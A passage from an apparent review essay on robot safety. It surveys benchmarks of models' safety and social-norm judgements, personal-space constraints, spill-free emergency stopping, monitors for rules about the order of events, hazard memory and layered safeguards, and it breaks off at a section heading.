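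In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Its answers differed from the human raters' by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in 56% of videos. In 0.75 seconds, the braking vehicle at 6 m/s covers 4.5 metres, which is more than its whole stopping distance.

The results were worst when the models had to apply a stated rule to a picture. Under a typical rule, the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects it may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule. The models had the constraint in words, so the problem was grounding. They had to judge from an image which objects were too heavy or would swing out of a simple clamp because most of their weight was at one end.

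After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples that listed every object in the picture and checked each one against the rule, it broke the rules less often than any of the other models, and its reasoning was half as long. But small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for a robot that has to respond quickly without an internet connection.

Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which human raters disagreed from the benchmark, because these have no clear correct answer. This makes the scores more meaningful, but it probably also makes the task easier, because it removes many of the cases in which the requirement is hardest to specify.

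All of these models have since been superseded, so current ones may do much better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe requests from the model that controls its movements, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to what a working robot has to do. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety report. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains for the planning model on earlier tests of following safety instructions and detecting people.

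Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the robot moves safely. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour and doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A good model would probably object to moving the lamp if a description mentioned the cord round the pitcher's handle. But in the room, the robot would be told only to "move the lamp", which breaks no sensible constitution, and it would have to find the cord itself.

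Google's new planning model can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and let it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as part of the company's ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A guarantee would need a limit on how late the model can notice someone and on how long the robot then takes to stop. If noticing and stopping each took a second, a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would cover 3 metres before it stopped.

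## How far can social norms and felt safety be turned into constraints?

Physical safety means that the robot does no bodily harm, perceived safety is how safe people feel around it, and norm compliance means following the customs of a place, such as queueing, knocking and staying out of other people's bedrooms. A robot can always stop in time and still frighten people, or be rude without frightening anyone. A safety filter could enforce any of these three requirements if an engineer could write the margin function for it. For collisions, the margin is a distance, but it is much less obvious what to measure for feelings and customs.

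### Unharmed but uncomfortable

*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that supports a patient's limb while a nurse treats a wound. The arm may avoid every collision and still move unacceptably, by passing close to the patient's face or blocking the nurse's access to the wound.

A robot can also break a social norm without hurting anyone or making anyone feel unsafe, for example by entering an empty bedroom to borrow a charger while the owner is out. Polite behavior can even cause harm. In the airport scene that Salvini and colleagues imagined, the trouble starts when the humanoid gently touches a woman's shoulder and asks her to let it through.

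Engineers mostly measure physical safety. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a humanoid hug people with adjustable force limits of 5 to 15 newtons. Another controller adjusts a robot arm's safety margin based on the uncertainty in its predictions of the person's hand movements, which cut violations of the safety zone about tenfold. Neither study measured how safe people felt.

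Even if researchers did ask, a filter could not use much of what they learned. According to the survey, perceived safety depends on a robot's appearance, movements and closeness, and is closely tied to comfort, trust and a sense of control. A filter can change how the robot moves but not what it looks like, and in one experiment people trusted a robot arm more than a humanoid. The robot also has no reliable way to sense how safe a person feels. In one study, robot failures lowered the trust people reported without changing how they spoke. Researchers measure trust mainly by questionnaire, and answers given afterwards can't serve as l(x).

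### Does clearer motion feel safer?

A robot can at least calculate how clearly its motion shows what it is about to do. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The experiment compared three kinds of motion:

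- Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything, however strange the route.
- Predictable motion takes the efficient route that people would expect if they already knew which cup the robot wanted.
- Legible motion exaggerates the route so that people who don't know can guess early.

The legible planner uses a model of the person's guess. If all cups are equally likely at the start, then after part of the movement

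probability of a cup ∝ exp(−effort wasted so far if that cup is the goal)

Suppose a robot arm can reach for either of two cups. If it moves efficiently towards the right cup, it has wasted no effort so far if that cup is the goal, and only 0.2 units if the goal is the left cup, so the model gives the right cup a probability of 55%. If the arm swings further to the right, it might waste 0.1 units on the way to the right cup but 1.1 on the way to the left, which raises the probability to 73%. The planner looks for the path with the highest average probability for the true goal, giving more weight to the early part of the movement.

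People coordinated better with predictable motion than with functional motion, and better still with legible motion. Nguyen and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, report that legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the robot's goal by 33% but did not improve perceived safety. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Its questionnaire also combined safety with comfort, so "I feel safe working next to the robot" counted alongside "I believe the robot likes me". The result is therefore weak evidence that legibility has no effect on felt safety, though it does suggest that people can infer a robot's goal much faster without feeling much safer.

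By contrast, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. The findings may differ partly because the effect of legible motion depends on what the robot makes clear. In a hallway experiment, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) found that robots that signalled their final destination raised people's workload and made them walk less smoothly. Robots that signalled which side they would pass on, and kept adapting to the person, did better on perceived competence and comfort. This makes sense because someone meeting a robot in a hallway needs to know which way to step more than where the robot is going.

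### One person in a corridor

Personal space is the easiest social norm to express as a number, although Salvini and colleagues criticised ISO 13482 for neglecting it. Roboticists often borrow the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in 1966. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets them at about 0.5 metres for intimate distance, 1.2 metres for personal distance and 3.7 metres for social distance.

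Suppose a delivery robot meets someone standing in a corridor. If it drives straight on, it will pass 0.8 metres from the person. If it keeps to the far wall, it will pass at 1.1 metres and take one second longer. Both routes enter the person's 1.2-metre personal zone, and there is no other way through. The robot predicts that the person will move on in 30 seconds.

A hard constraint uses the barrier function h = distance − 1.2. The robot stops at the edge of the zone and waits until the person moves, even if that takes an hour.

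The person can also break this constraint by walking up to the robot. SoGuDiff assumes that people walk at about 1.34 m/s and that its robot moves at 1 m/s at most, so the robot couldn't keep its distance from someone who keeps approaching. In Hamilton-Jacobi terms, if the disturbance includes a person who may walk anywhere, V is negative at every starting distance and there is no safe set. The engineer has to weaken the rule, for instance by only forbidding the robot to move closer to anyone inside the zone, which the robot can always obey by standing still.

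A weighted cost lets the robot trade personal space against time:

cost = extra seconds + w × centimetres inside the zone

The robot picks the option with the lowest cost, so its behaviour depends on w.

| Option | Extra time | Depth inside zone | Cost if w = 0.01 | Cost if w = 0.1 | Cost if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight past | 0 s | 40 cm | 0.4 | 4 | 200 |
| Keep to the far wall | 1 s | 10 cm | 1.1 | 2 | 51 |
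| Wait | 30 s | 0 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the smallest weight the robot drives straight past, with the middle one it keeps to the far wall, and with the largest it waits. The norm "respect people's personal space" doesn't determine which weight is right. The robot's behavior also depends on the task. If the delivery becomes urgent and each second counts ten times as much, the robot with w = 0.1 drives straight past, because the cost function gives 4 for that route and 11 for the far wall.

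Under a strict priority order, the robot compares its options on the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Suppose the order is to avoid collisions, arrive no more than 20 seconds late, intrude as little as possible, and only then save time. Waiting fails the second rule. The other two options satisfy it, so the robot keeps to the far wall, which takes it 10 centimetres into the zone instead of 40. If personal space ranked above punctuality, the robot would wait, as it does under the hard constraint, but if the person walked up to it, it could still choose the movement that intrudes least.

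A priority order needs no weights, but it can be absurdly rigid. This robot would spend 19 seconds to gain one more centimetre of distance. The right order also depends on the reason for each rule. Keeping 1.2 metres away from people for their comfort can probably rank below delivering someone's medicine, but the same distance might belong near the top if the person in the corridor had an infectious disease.

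### A planner with adjustable manners

SoGuDiff lets an operator change a robot's social style without retraining it. Four settings, each between −1 and 1, control how much room the robot leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how strongly it avoids splitting groups. Schaible and colleagues generated training examples by varying one setting at a time in a planner that minimised a weighted social cost. For the room setting, the cost uses Hall's zones of interpersonal distance, with a radius that grows from 0.5 metres at −1 to 1.2 metres at 0 and 3.7 metres at 1.

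The examples train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path by removing a little noise at each step. At every step, the network estimates the noise several times: without any information, with the scene alone, and with the scene plus each setting in turn. It then combines the estimates:

result = blank + wₛ × (scene − blank) + sum of wᵢ × (scene with setting i − scene)

The weights wᵢ always add up to 5 and are split equally among the nonzero settings, so a single setting gets 5 and four settings get 1.25 each. A separate optimiser then adjusts the path to fit the robot's physical limits and avoid obstacles. If it can't find an acceptable path, the robot stops.

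In 500 simulated scenes, raising the first setting from −1 to 1 increased the average distance to the nearest person from 2.27 to 3.28 metres and the share of runs that timed out from 0% to 5%. Raising the group setting from −1 to 1 cut the time the robot spent between two people walking together from 20% to 7.5%. No single-setting test produced a collision.

The weakness of weighted costs is that one setting can cancel another when they conflict. When Schaible and colleagues set a robot to pass people closely and defer fully to groups, the first preference almost cancelled the second. The robot spent 17.2% of its time between people walking together, hardly less than the 18% with every setting at zero. A strict priority order would have required someone to decide in advance which norm should give way.

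Schaible and colleagues state that the system offers no safety guarantees. It assumes that people keep walking at a constant velocity, and very cautious settings can make the robot freeze in a crowd. In simulation, the pedestrians did not react to the robot at all. The team demonstrated different styles on a real wheeled robot, but measured only distances, times and rates. These measurements show that the robot leaves more room when told to, but they don't establish whether people feel safer.

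### Norms that nobody mentions

An operator who moves a setting has already decided which norm matters. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether AI models notice a norm when nobody mentions it. Their benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven types of task, in five groups:

- Public rules: crossing a road, waiting in a queue.
- Etiquette and interaction: not interrupting, giving way, approaching people before talking to them.
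- Resource responsibility: turning off taps, returning shared objects, washing used dishes.
- Privacy and ownership: staying out of private rooms, respecting belongings.
- Social relationships: giving priority to an elder.

In every scene, the model can reach its goal either by following the norm or by breaking it. For example, it might have to cross a road with a crosswalk a short distance away. The model receives the view from the robot's camera and outputs a sequence of actions. The benchmark separately scores whether the model reaches the goal and whether it follows the norm.

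GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three conditions. Without a hint, they reached the goal in 67.4% of runs, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%, which is about three in ten of the runs that reached the goal. Norm compliance rose to 43.9% with a hint that named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when the hint stated the exact rule.

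The gap was widest for norms about other people's property and shared spaces. Without a hint, the models never returned a shared object or washed the dishes when they should have. They stayed out of private rooms in 0.7% of runs without a hint, and in 71.3% of runs when told the rule.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help to find out what it was missing.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
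|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant objects, without the rule | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a small model trained for this purpose | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Retrieving general norms hardly helped, which suggests that a long robot constitution will not be enough. Describing the relevant objects helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that missing the relevant evidence is a bigger problem for the models than lacking the norm. This seems right, but the descriptions gave more help than they appear to, because the person who wrote them had to decide which objects were relevant, and that is much of what the model had failed to do by itself.

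When the models received the exact rule, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of runs, but failures in which they sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. They then had the same problem as the robot in the corridor, with no weight or priority order to resolve it.

The tasks were short and set in synthetic scenes, and the models only wrote plans. Newer models may do better. Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms aren't culturally universal, so a low score doesn't always mean that everyone would condemn the behaviour.

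### A week in a simulated household

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer interactions. Each of its six editions simulates a week in a household, and the 750 scored episodes cover 15 social skills, such as keeping a secret or knowing when a conversation is over. The simulated residents react to what the robot says and does. The robot also receives the household's rules and a record of earlier conversations, so the scores aren't comparable with those from NormAct.

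GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall success rate, at 83.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%. The older GPT-4o scored 24.3%. All the leading models did worst in the edition about managing several people at once, where even Astra passed only 77% of episodes. The best model from each of six developers passed, on average, 87.4% of the tests for remembering people's preferences but 66.1% of those for tracking what each person knew or believed. For example, a robot could remember that a resident took the afternoon off but forget that their partner thinks they are at work.

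A robot sometimes has to do more than refuse an unsafe request. In one episode, a young child asks for a cup that she thinks contains juice, but another resident has told the robot that it contains wine. If the robot only refuses, the cup stays within her reach, so the robot must move it away to pass. In this edition, which covers physical safety, the leading models other than GPT-4o each passed between 70% and 86% of episodes. Their most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities instead of fetching a responsible adult.

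LUDIUS also ranks safety strictly above tact. If one resident called another's cake good but privately found it too sweet, the robot shouldn't expose the white lie. But it must speak up about an allergy or spoiled food, however awkward that is.

Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring possible but leaves out situations where reasonable people would disagree. The simulated residents may also react differently from real ones. Each episode starts with a record of the robot behaving correctly all week, so the robot never has to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes, such as a tactless remark.

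### Is a norm a fact about the room?

A "Do Not Disturb" sign is as visible as the door it hangs on, which suggests that a robot could store norms alongside physical objects in its model of the world. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Before the robot acts, a language model lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence that would confirm them. The robot then checks its sensors, smart devices, access records and the institution's policies.

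For example, a user who tells the robot to vacuum the guest room assumes that the guest won't mind. The sign shows that the guest does mind, so the robot should ask, refuse or suggest another time. Zhang and colleagues treat broken norms and conflicts between users as two of five kinds of mismatch between an instruction and the world. The others are faulty logic, misjudged objects and steps in the wrong order. They tested the method on ten everyday cases, which illustrate it but are too few to estimate how often it fails.

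Grubert and colleagues, by contrast, caution against giving "soft, context-dependent assessments an unwarranted sense of precision". They write about headsets that show a nurse or worker the robot's planned movements. They want to represent social constraints, for instance as protected regions around a patient, but they want the nurse or worker to judge the plan and change it if necessary.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and each fits some norms better than others. A robot can check facts such as whether there is a sign on a door or whether a cupboard belongs to someone else. But how close it can come to a nervous patient's face before it is too close is a matter of judgement. Encoding that limit as h = distance − 1.2 makes it look like a measurement, although no patient could tell 1.19 metres from 1.21.

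Conformal prediction could give the number a better basis. An engineer might survey people on the closest distance at which they feel comfortable and find that 1.4 metres will be enough for the next person with at least 90% probability. But the robot would still come too close every day to a resident who needs 2 metres. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 39 studies, mostly in laboratories, which found that comfortable distances also vary with people's movement and the context. None of the studies examined cultural differences.

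### Whose norm counts?

LUDIUS provides some evidence that models can follow customs that may be unfamiliar. One edition follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children. Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes and tested seven models. Of the 57 runs that had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. But the models received both versions in writing, so the test doesn't show what a robot should do when a guest arrives with different customs and nobody has said whose rules apply.

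A robot can settle some disagreements by following the stricter preference. If a resident is happy with a distance of 0.8 metres and a guest wants 1.5, then 1.5 satisfies both, though the robot will get stuck in corridors more often and the resident may wait longer for a drink because of the guest's preference. Other disagreements can't be settled this way, because a robot can't pass on the left and the right at once, or serve both the children and the elders first.

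In a hospital, many people might then claim the right to decide. Grubert and colleagues mention nurses, physicians, trainees, patients and relatives. They propose that the headset show who may currently command the robot, what that authority covers and who can override it. At the bedside, the nurse remains responsible for the care, and the robot must distinguish authorised commands from other talk, including what the patient says. This could prevent dangerous confusion, but a robot that listens only for authorised commands could ignore a patient who says "that's too close", which is the most direct measurement of felt safety available.

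## Can the robot still act safely once it knows the rule?

If a patient says "that's too close" to a robot arm that is supporting their leg, the robot learns a rule it is already breaking. It can't simply let go, and it may have no room to back away. In Tsai and colleagues' terms, the protection is now valid, because the robot has the right constraint, but it may not be viable, because the robot may have no way to satisfy it.

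Correcting the constraint can also remove an escape route that the robot's plan relied on. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A clearance of 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision, but the paper suggests 1 metre because the pan is hot.

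Suppose the child is 0.8 metres away when the robot works out that the pan is hot. The old constraint, h = distance − 0.3, gives h = 0.5, but the new one, h = distance − 1, gives h = −0.2. Nothing in the room has moved, but the robot is now outside its safe set, so its guarantee no longer applies. A barrier condition would still require the robot to back away, but the child may walk faster than the robot can retreat.

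The old constraint was no safer and only hid the danger. But a late correction can be nearly as bad as none. If the robot had corrected the constraint when the child was 3 metres away, it would have had 2 metres to spare.

### A stop that spills the water

The usual fallback is an emergency stop, but whether stopping is safe can depend on what the robot is carrying. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a delivery robot's normal stop is harmless when its container is empty. If the container is full of water and someone walks in front of the robot, the same stop throws water at that person.

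In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) measured this effect on a real Franka arm holding a cylinder of water. Their controller models the water as a pendulum that swings at the same frequency as the water sloshes. For a container 8 centimetres wide and filled to 10 centimetres, the pendulum is 2.1 centimetres long and swings about 3.4 times a second.

The controller plans the next two seconds of motion and updates the plan 20 times a second. It looks for the fastest stop that keeps the water's surface within 5 degrees of its normal position in the container, and it can tilt the container to follow the water. In the test, the arm was moving at about 0.49 m/s when the stop began.

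| Controller | Stopping time | Largest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct model | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Model pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |
| Model pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |

In this container, the water spilled at a tilt of 22.3 degrees, which raises it by 16.4 millimetres at the wall. A tilt of 5.3 degrees raises it by only 3.7 millimetres.

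Stopping without a spill took 0.14 seconds longer. If the arm slowed at a constant rate, the gentler stop would need only about 3 centimetres more space, but a robot that waits until the last safe moment to start its usual hard stop doesn't have that space. It has to either hit the person or spill the water. Tsai and colleagues would have it avoid the person first and then limit the spill. If the cup held scalding coffee, bumping the person lightly might be better than spilling it.

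Hynninen and Kyrki compared their controller with a version that lacked the liquid model but still penalized jerky motion. The arm's built-in emergency stop might therefore spill more, but they didn't test it. The table covers only one motion, and the tilt limit is a heavily weighted penalty rather than a guarantee. The method assumes the arm can move freely in any direction while stopping, which may not be true beside a hospital bed.

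The controller also needs to know the container's shape and how full it is. A robot that wrongly thinks an opaque container is empty will choose the hard stop. So a mistake about the current situation also makes the robot wrong about which fallbacks it has.

### Refusing is not the same as recovering

Software safeguards often have an even simpler fallback, which is to refuse. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) point out that most safeguards for generative AI block outputs classified as unacceptable. The system then does nothing, which they say is "not always a safe choice".

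For example, the braking vehicle from earlier, travelling at 6 m/s and 4 metres from a wall, can still stop with 40 centimetres to spare. If a safeguard rejects the planner's command and waits a tenth of a second for a better one, the vehicle coasts 60 centimetres and can no longer avoid the wall.

Pandya and colleagues instead train a safeguard that predicts where an action will lead and replaces a risky action with a safe one. Like the latent safety filters for robots, it uses reinforcement learning in a learned representation of the world. They tested it on language-model agents in simulated driving and online commerce, where the failures included collisions and bankruptcy. They report that it reliably steered the agents away from these failures without hurting task performance. This supports the idea that a safeguard can do better than just refuse an action, but the tests didn't involve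 physical robots, so they give little evidence of how easily a robot could recover with a full cup or a hot pan.

In Kim and colleagues' example, a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the robot's plan and leave it standing in the child's path, holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would rather the robot slow down, keep its distance and put the pan down farther away. Tsai and colleagues call this kind of result safe non-completion and want tests to score it separately from unsafe failures and unnecessary refusals. Otherwise, a robot that freezes with the pan could get the same score as one that puts it down safely.

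### Rules that outlast the task

The half-rinsed cloth, which may still hold paint, poses a different problem. The robot can easily obey a rule against wiping with it, but may no longer know that the rule applies. Tsai and colleagues write that the robot could forget the restriction when its task changes, treat an attempted rinse as a completed one, or confuse the cloth with another that looks like it.

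*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses temporal logic to keep track of such rules. A person states a rule in English, a language model translates it into a formula, and an expert checks the formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch. Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.

For the cloth rule, (not wipe) U rinse, the automaton starts in a "not rinsed" state and blocks wiping. When the robot reports a rinse, the automaton moves to a "rinsed" state and allows wiping. Changing the task does not affect the restriction as long as the automaton keeps running.

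When the language model that plans the robot's actions proposes a forbidden step, Safety Chip blocks it and explains why. In one example, the planner proposes going straight to the bathroom, but the rules require the robot to enter the bedroom, then the living room, before the bathroom. After two error messages, the planner produces a route through all three rooms in that order. If the planner can't use explanations, Safety Chip stops the robot, which may be unsafe if the robot is holding something.

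The method assumes that the system always has correct information about which statements are true, and in the tests the simulator supplied it. In a real home, if a cloth were wrongly logged as rinsed, the automaton would move to the wrong state. The robot would then wipe the chair with a cloth that still has paint on it, and the monitor would not detect a violation.

The formula also covers only the first spill. Once the robot has rinsed the cloth, the formula always allows wiping, even if the cloth picks up more paint. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the robot, after every contamination, to avoid contact with clean things until it has sanitised whatever was contaminated. This rule can apply to many objects because it refers to properties such as "raw" or "contaminated" rather than to a particular cloth or piece of meat.

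SafeManip monitors robots but doesn't control them. According to *MANIGUARD* (2026), earlier safety tests based on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, mainly check one moment at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about the order of events. Huang and colleagues monitored seven robot policies on LIBERO and on 50 kitchen tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa365, with 50 runs per task.

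Violations were counted per opportunity, so a policy couldn't look safe just by doing very little. On LIBERO, the policies that completed more tasks also had fewer violations per opportunity. On the more complex kitchen tasks, the more successful policies tended to have more violations per opportunity, although with only five policies this could be chance. Successful runs on both sets of tasks included violations, so finishing a task doesn't show that the robot followed the rules.

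In the kitchen tasks, policies broke the contamination rule between 1.15 and 1.96 times per contamination. The rate can exceed one because a contaminated gripper can touch several clean things before anyone cleans it. The tasks caused the contamination, so Huang and colleagues treat this result as a feature of the benchmark rather than a fair measure of the policies. SafeManip also takes objects' positions and contacts from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate them with its sensors.

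### Remembering what the camera no longer shows

A robot can also keep a record of hazards it saw earlier. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to water a plant next to a power strip. The robot saw the power strip earlier, but the strip is outside the camera's view when the robot is ready to pour. A planner that uses only the current image pours anyway.

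The SafeMem system stores objects and the relations between them, such as "the power strip is near the plant", and keeps this information when the objects go out of view. A language model checks each proposed action against this memory before the robot acts. If it finds a risk, it outputs an explanation of the problem and prompts the planner for another action, such as moving the plant first.

In simulated household tasks with a single camera, the robot completed 59% of tasks safely with SafeMem. This fell to 21% when the language model checked for risks using only the current image. The robot still completed about as many tasks overall (75%, compared with 79% with SafeMem), so the memory seems to have made it safer rather than more capable. These figures are averages over four types of hazard, and every score for fire hazards is 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests the tests included very few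 fire tasks.

SafeMem's memory can still be wrong in ways that matter for the cloth. It updates some relations based on what the robot tried to do, so after a command to put an object in a container, it records that the object is inside. It matches objects between images by how much their outlines overlap, so if someone moved the cloth while the robot was looking elsewhere, the robot might treat it as a new object with no history.

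The planner can also ignore warnings. To prevent endless disagreement between the planner and the risk checker, SafeMem has the planner obey each warning only with a set probability. If that probability were 90% and the planner kept proposing the same dangerous action, it would have a 41% chance of taking that action within five attempts.

### What should lift a restriction?

Tsai and colleagues argue that a restriction on an object should end only when the robot has evidence that the object's physical condition has changed. The evidence can be a new observation, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model. They want the robot's memory to store each restriction with the object it applies to, the evidence for its current status and the evidence needed to lift it. Inspecting the cloth after rinsing could provide that evidence, but starting to rinse it wouldn't. If the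 evidence is missing or out of date, the robot keeps the restriction while it checks again, washes the cloth again or asks someone.

An authorised person can also change a requirement. If a homeowner tells the robot to stay out of a bedroom and a guest later asks it to fetch something from there, the guest's request is a task and doesn't cancel the restriction. The robot therefore has to record who set each restriction and why.

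To test such a memory, Tsai and colleagues propose an experiment that nobody has run yet. The robot would see the same final scene after different histories. In one, someone has verified that the cloth is clean. In another, an interruption stopped the rinse. In a third, the log lists the cloth as clean but nobody has checked. The testers would then measure how much paint ends up on a piece of white fabric.

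Requiring evidence also has a drawback, because some conditions are hard to verify. A robot that picked up five restrictions a day and cleared four would have 30 left after a month, and eventually it would be allowed to touch very little. The designers would have to decide which restrictions are worth checking, probably based on how much harm a mistake could do. For example, raw chicken juice on a salad bowl could make someone ill, while paint on a chair is only annoying.

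### Slow reasoning above fast control

Even with a good memory, the robot has to apply what it knows in time. Large models can take several seconds to interpret a scene, as CORE did with its wet-floor signs, while motor commands have to follow one another within milliseconds. Tsai and colleagues count the delay from a change in the room to a change in the robot's motion, including the time taken by perception, reasoning, controller updates and any movements the robot has already committed to. A robot that sends 50 commands a second will still react late if they all rely on a judgement that is four seconds old.

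Several designs therefore let a fast system act while a slower one thinks. Tsai and colleagues give three examples:

- Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan while a separate model controls the robot's movements.
- TIC-VLA, a navigation system, allows for the fact that its reasoning arrives late.
- FEARL gives a small safety module its own sensor data and a limited amount of context from a larger model.

The fast system still needs a rule to apply. If the robot with the hot pan starts to reason about heat only when it sees the child, and this takes four seconds, a child walking at 1 m/s will cover 4 metres before the robot has an answer. The slow model could instead attach the rule "keep 1 metre from people" to the pan as soon as the robot picks it up. The fast system would then only have to detect a person and measure the distance, and Safe-SAGE already updated its map of people about 15 times a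 second.

Preparing rules in advance works only for hazards that the slow model has identified, and the rules can become outdated. For example, a hot pan may need a 1-metre clearance, but not after it cools. Translating a safety requirement into a simple rule can also lose part of its meaning. Tsai and colleagues note that keeping a person safe may depend on distance, force, temperature and the object in the robot's hand together, so no single distance will be right in every case.

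When the fast system doesn't have a rule, Kim and colleagues suggest that it make cautious adjustments until the slower check has finished. A robot that slows from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s during a four-second wait travels 40 centimetres instead of 2 metres. Slowing down helps with a wet floor, but it doesn't stop a child from walking into the pan.

The robot can also look further ahead. Tsai and colleagues describe Predictive Semantic Safety, a system in which a VLM predicts physical events and the robot checks whether a backup manoeuvre would still be possible. They warn that the robot's response to one predicted hazard mustn't create another. For example, it might avoid a collision so sharply that it spills a hot drink.

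### One safeguard or several?

Kim and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can handle all of these problems, because they differ in kind and in speed. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect that a plan is inappropriate, and a model that can is too slow to prevent collisions. They propose separate modules that monitor the robot's perception, plans and commands. A "decision gate" can reject a plan, and an "action gate" can change or block the commands that follow from it. Every command must pass through the action gate before it reaches the motors.

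Kim and colleagues favor separate modules over one safeguard trained to do everything, because engineers can test or replace one module without retraining the rest. They argue that a single safeguard would be fragile when tasks or surroundings differ from its training, and that its training data would contain few catastrophic failures. They also argue that if safety is built into the robot's main model, nothing can block a dangerous command when that model is wrong.

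These are good reasons to prefer modules, but they don't establish the title's claim that modules are necessary. The paper reports no experiments, and its hot-pan example partly counts against that claim. The robot freezes because the decision gate rejects the plan without taking into account what the action gate could do. A single safeguard that evaluated the child, the pan and the motion together might not have this problem.

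Kim and colleagues propose coordinating the gates. The monitoring modules represent the danger as a moving region around the child that the action gate can enforce, and the decision gate approves the plan if the action gate can keep the robot out of that region. Coordination also prevents each module from adding its own safety margin until the robot can hardly move. But the action gate now depends on another module to detect that the pan is hot, and if that module is wrong, the gate will enforce the wrong distance.

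Tsai and colleagues raise a broader version of this concern. The planner, monitor and controller may all work as designed but rely on the same outdated picture of the scene. For example, the robot might detect that the lamp's cord has caught on the pitcher, be interrupted, and later resume the task under an approval that no longer applies.

A second safeguard can help much less if it relies on the same scene record as the first. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each safeguard's errors come from the shared record, which is wrong for 5% of hazards. Both safeguards miss all of those, so together they miss about 5.3%. Adding a third safeguard that uses the same record would reduce this only to about 5%.

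Separate models may not solve the problem, because models from different developers can learn from the same data and fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for ways to measure how independent such safeguards are. A separate sensor may help more. For example, a thermal camera connected to the action gate could detect a hot pan even if the scene record listed it as cold. Tsai and colleagues also want safeguards to track where their evidence came from, which would at least reveal when two approvals depend on the same old image.

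## How much can be proved or measured when the world is open?

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a robot carry hot drinks between beds, and the manufacturer calls the robot "guaranteed safe". That could mean any of four things, and each rests on a different assumption about the safety requirement.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it assumes about the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof under a model | The cup never comes within 50 cm of a patient's face, if the models of the arm and the people are right | Someone has already written it as a formula |
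| Coverage probability | The corrected distance to the next face is not too generous, with at least 90% probability | Someone can measure the relevant quantity in every calibration example |
| Bound from finite trials | With 95% confidence, the robot spills in at most 10% of runs like the ones tested | Someone can recognise a violation when it happens |
| Benchmark score | A model's answers agree with human judgements on 92% of questions | Raters agree on the right answers |

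The proof and the coverage probability both need the requirement in mathematical form. In a trial, however, a nurse can see that a drink has spilled without defining a spill. A trial also counts every failure the nurse notices, whether it came from a wrong rule, a bad map or weak brakes. But it misses harm that appears after the run has ended, such as a fire from a blanket left on a heater.

A benchmark such as ASIMOV is the least demanding test of a robot because the robot doesn't have to move. Converting a score of 92% into a rate of spilled drinks requires further evidence.

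### Ninety-five per cent twice

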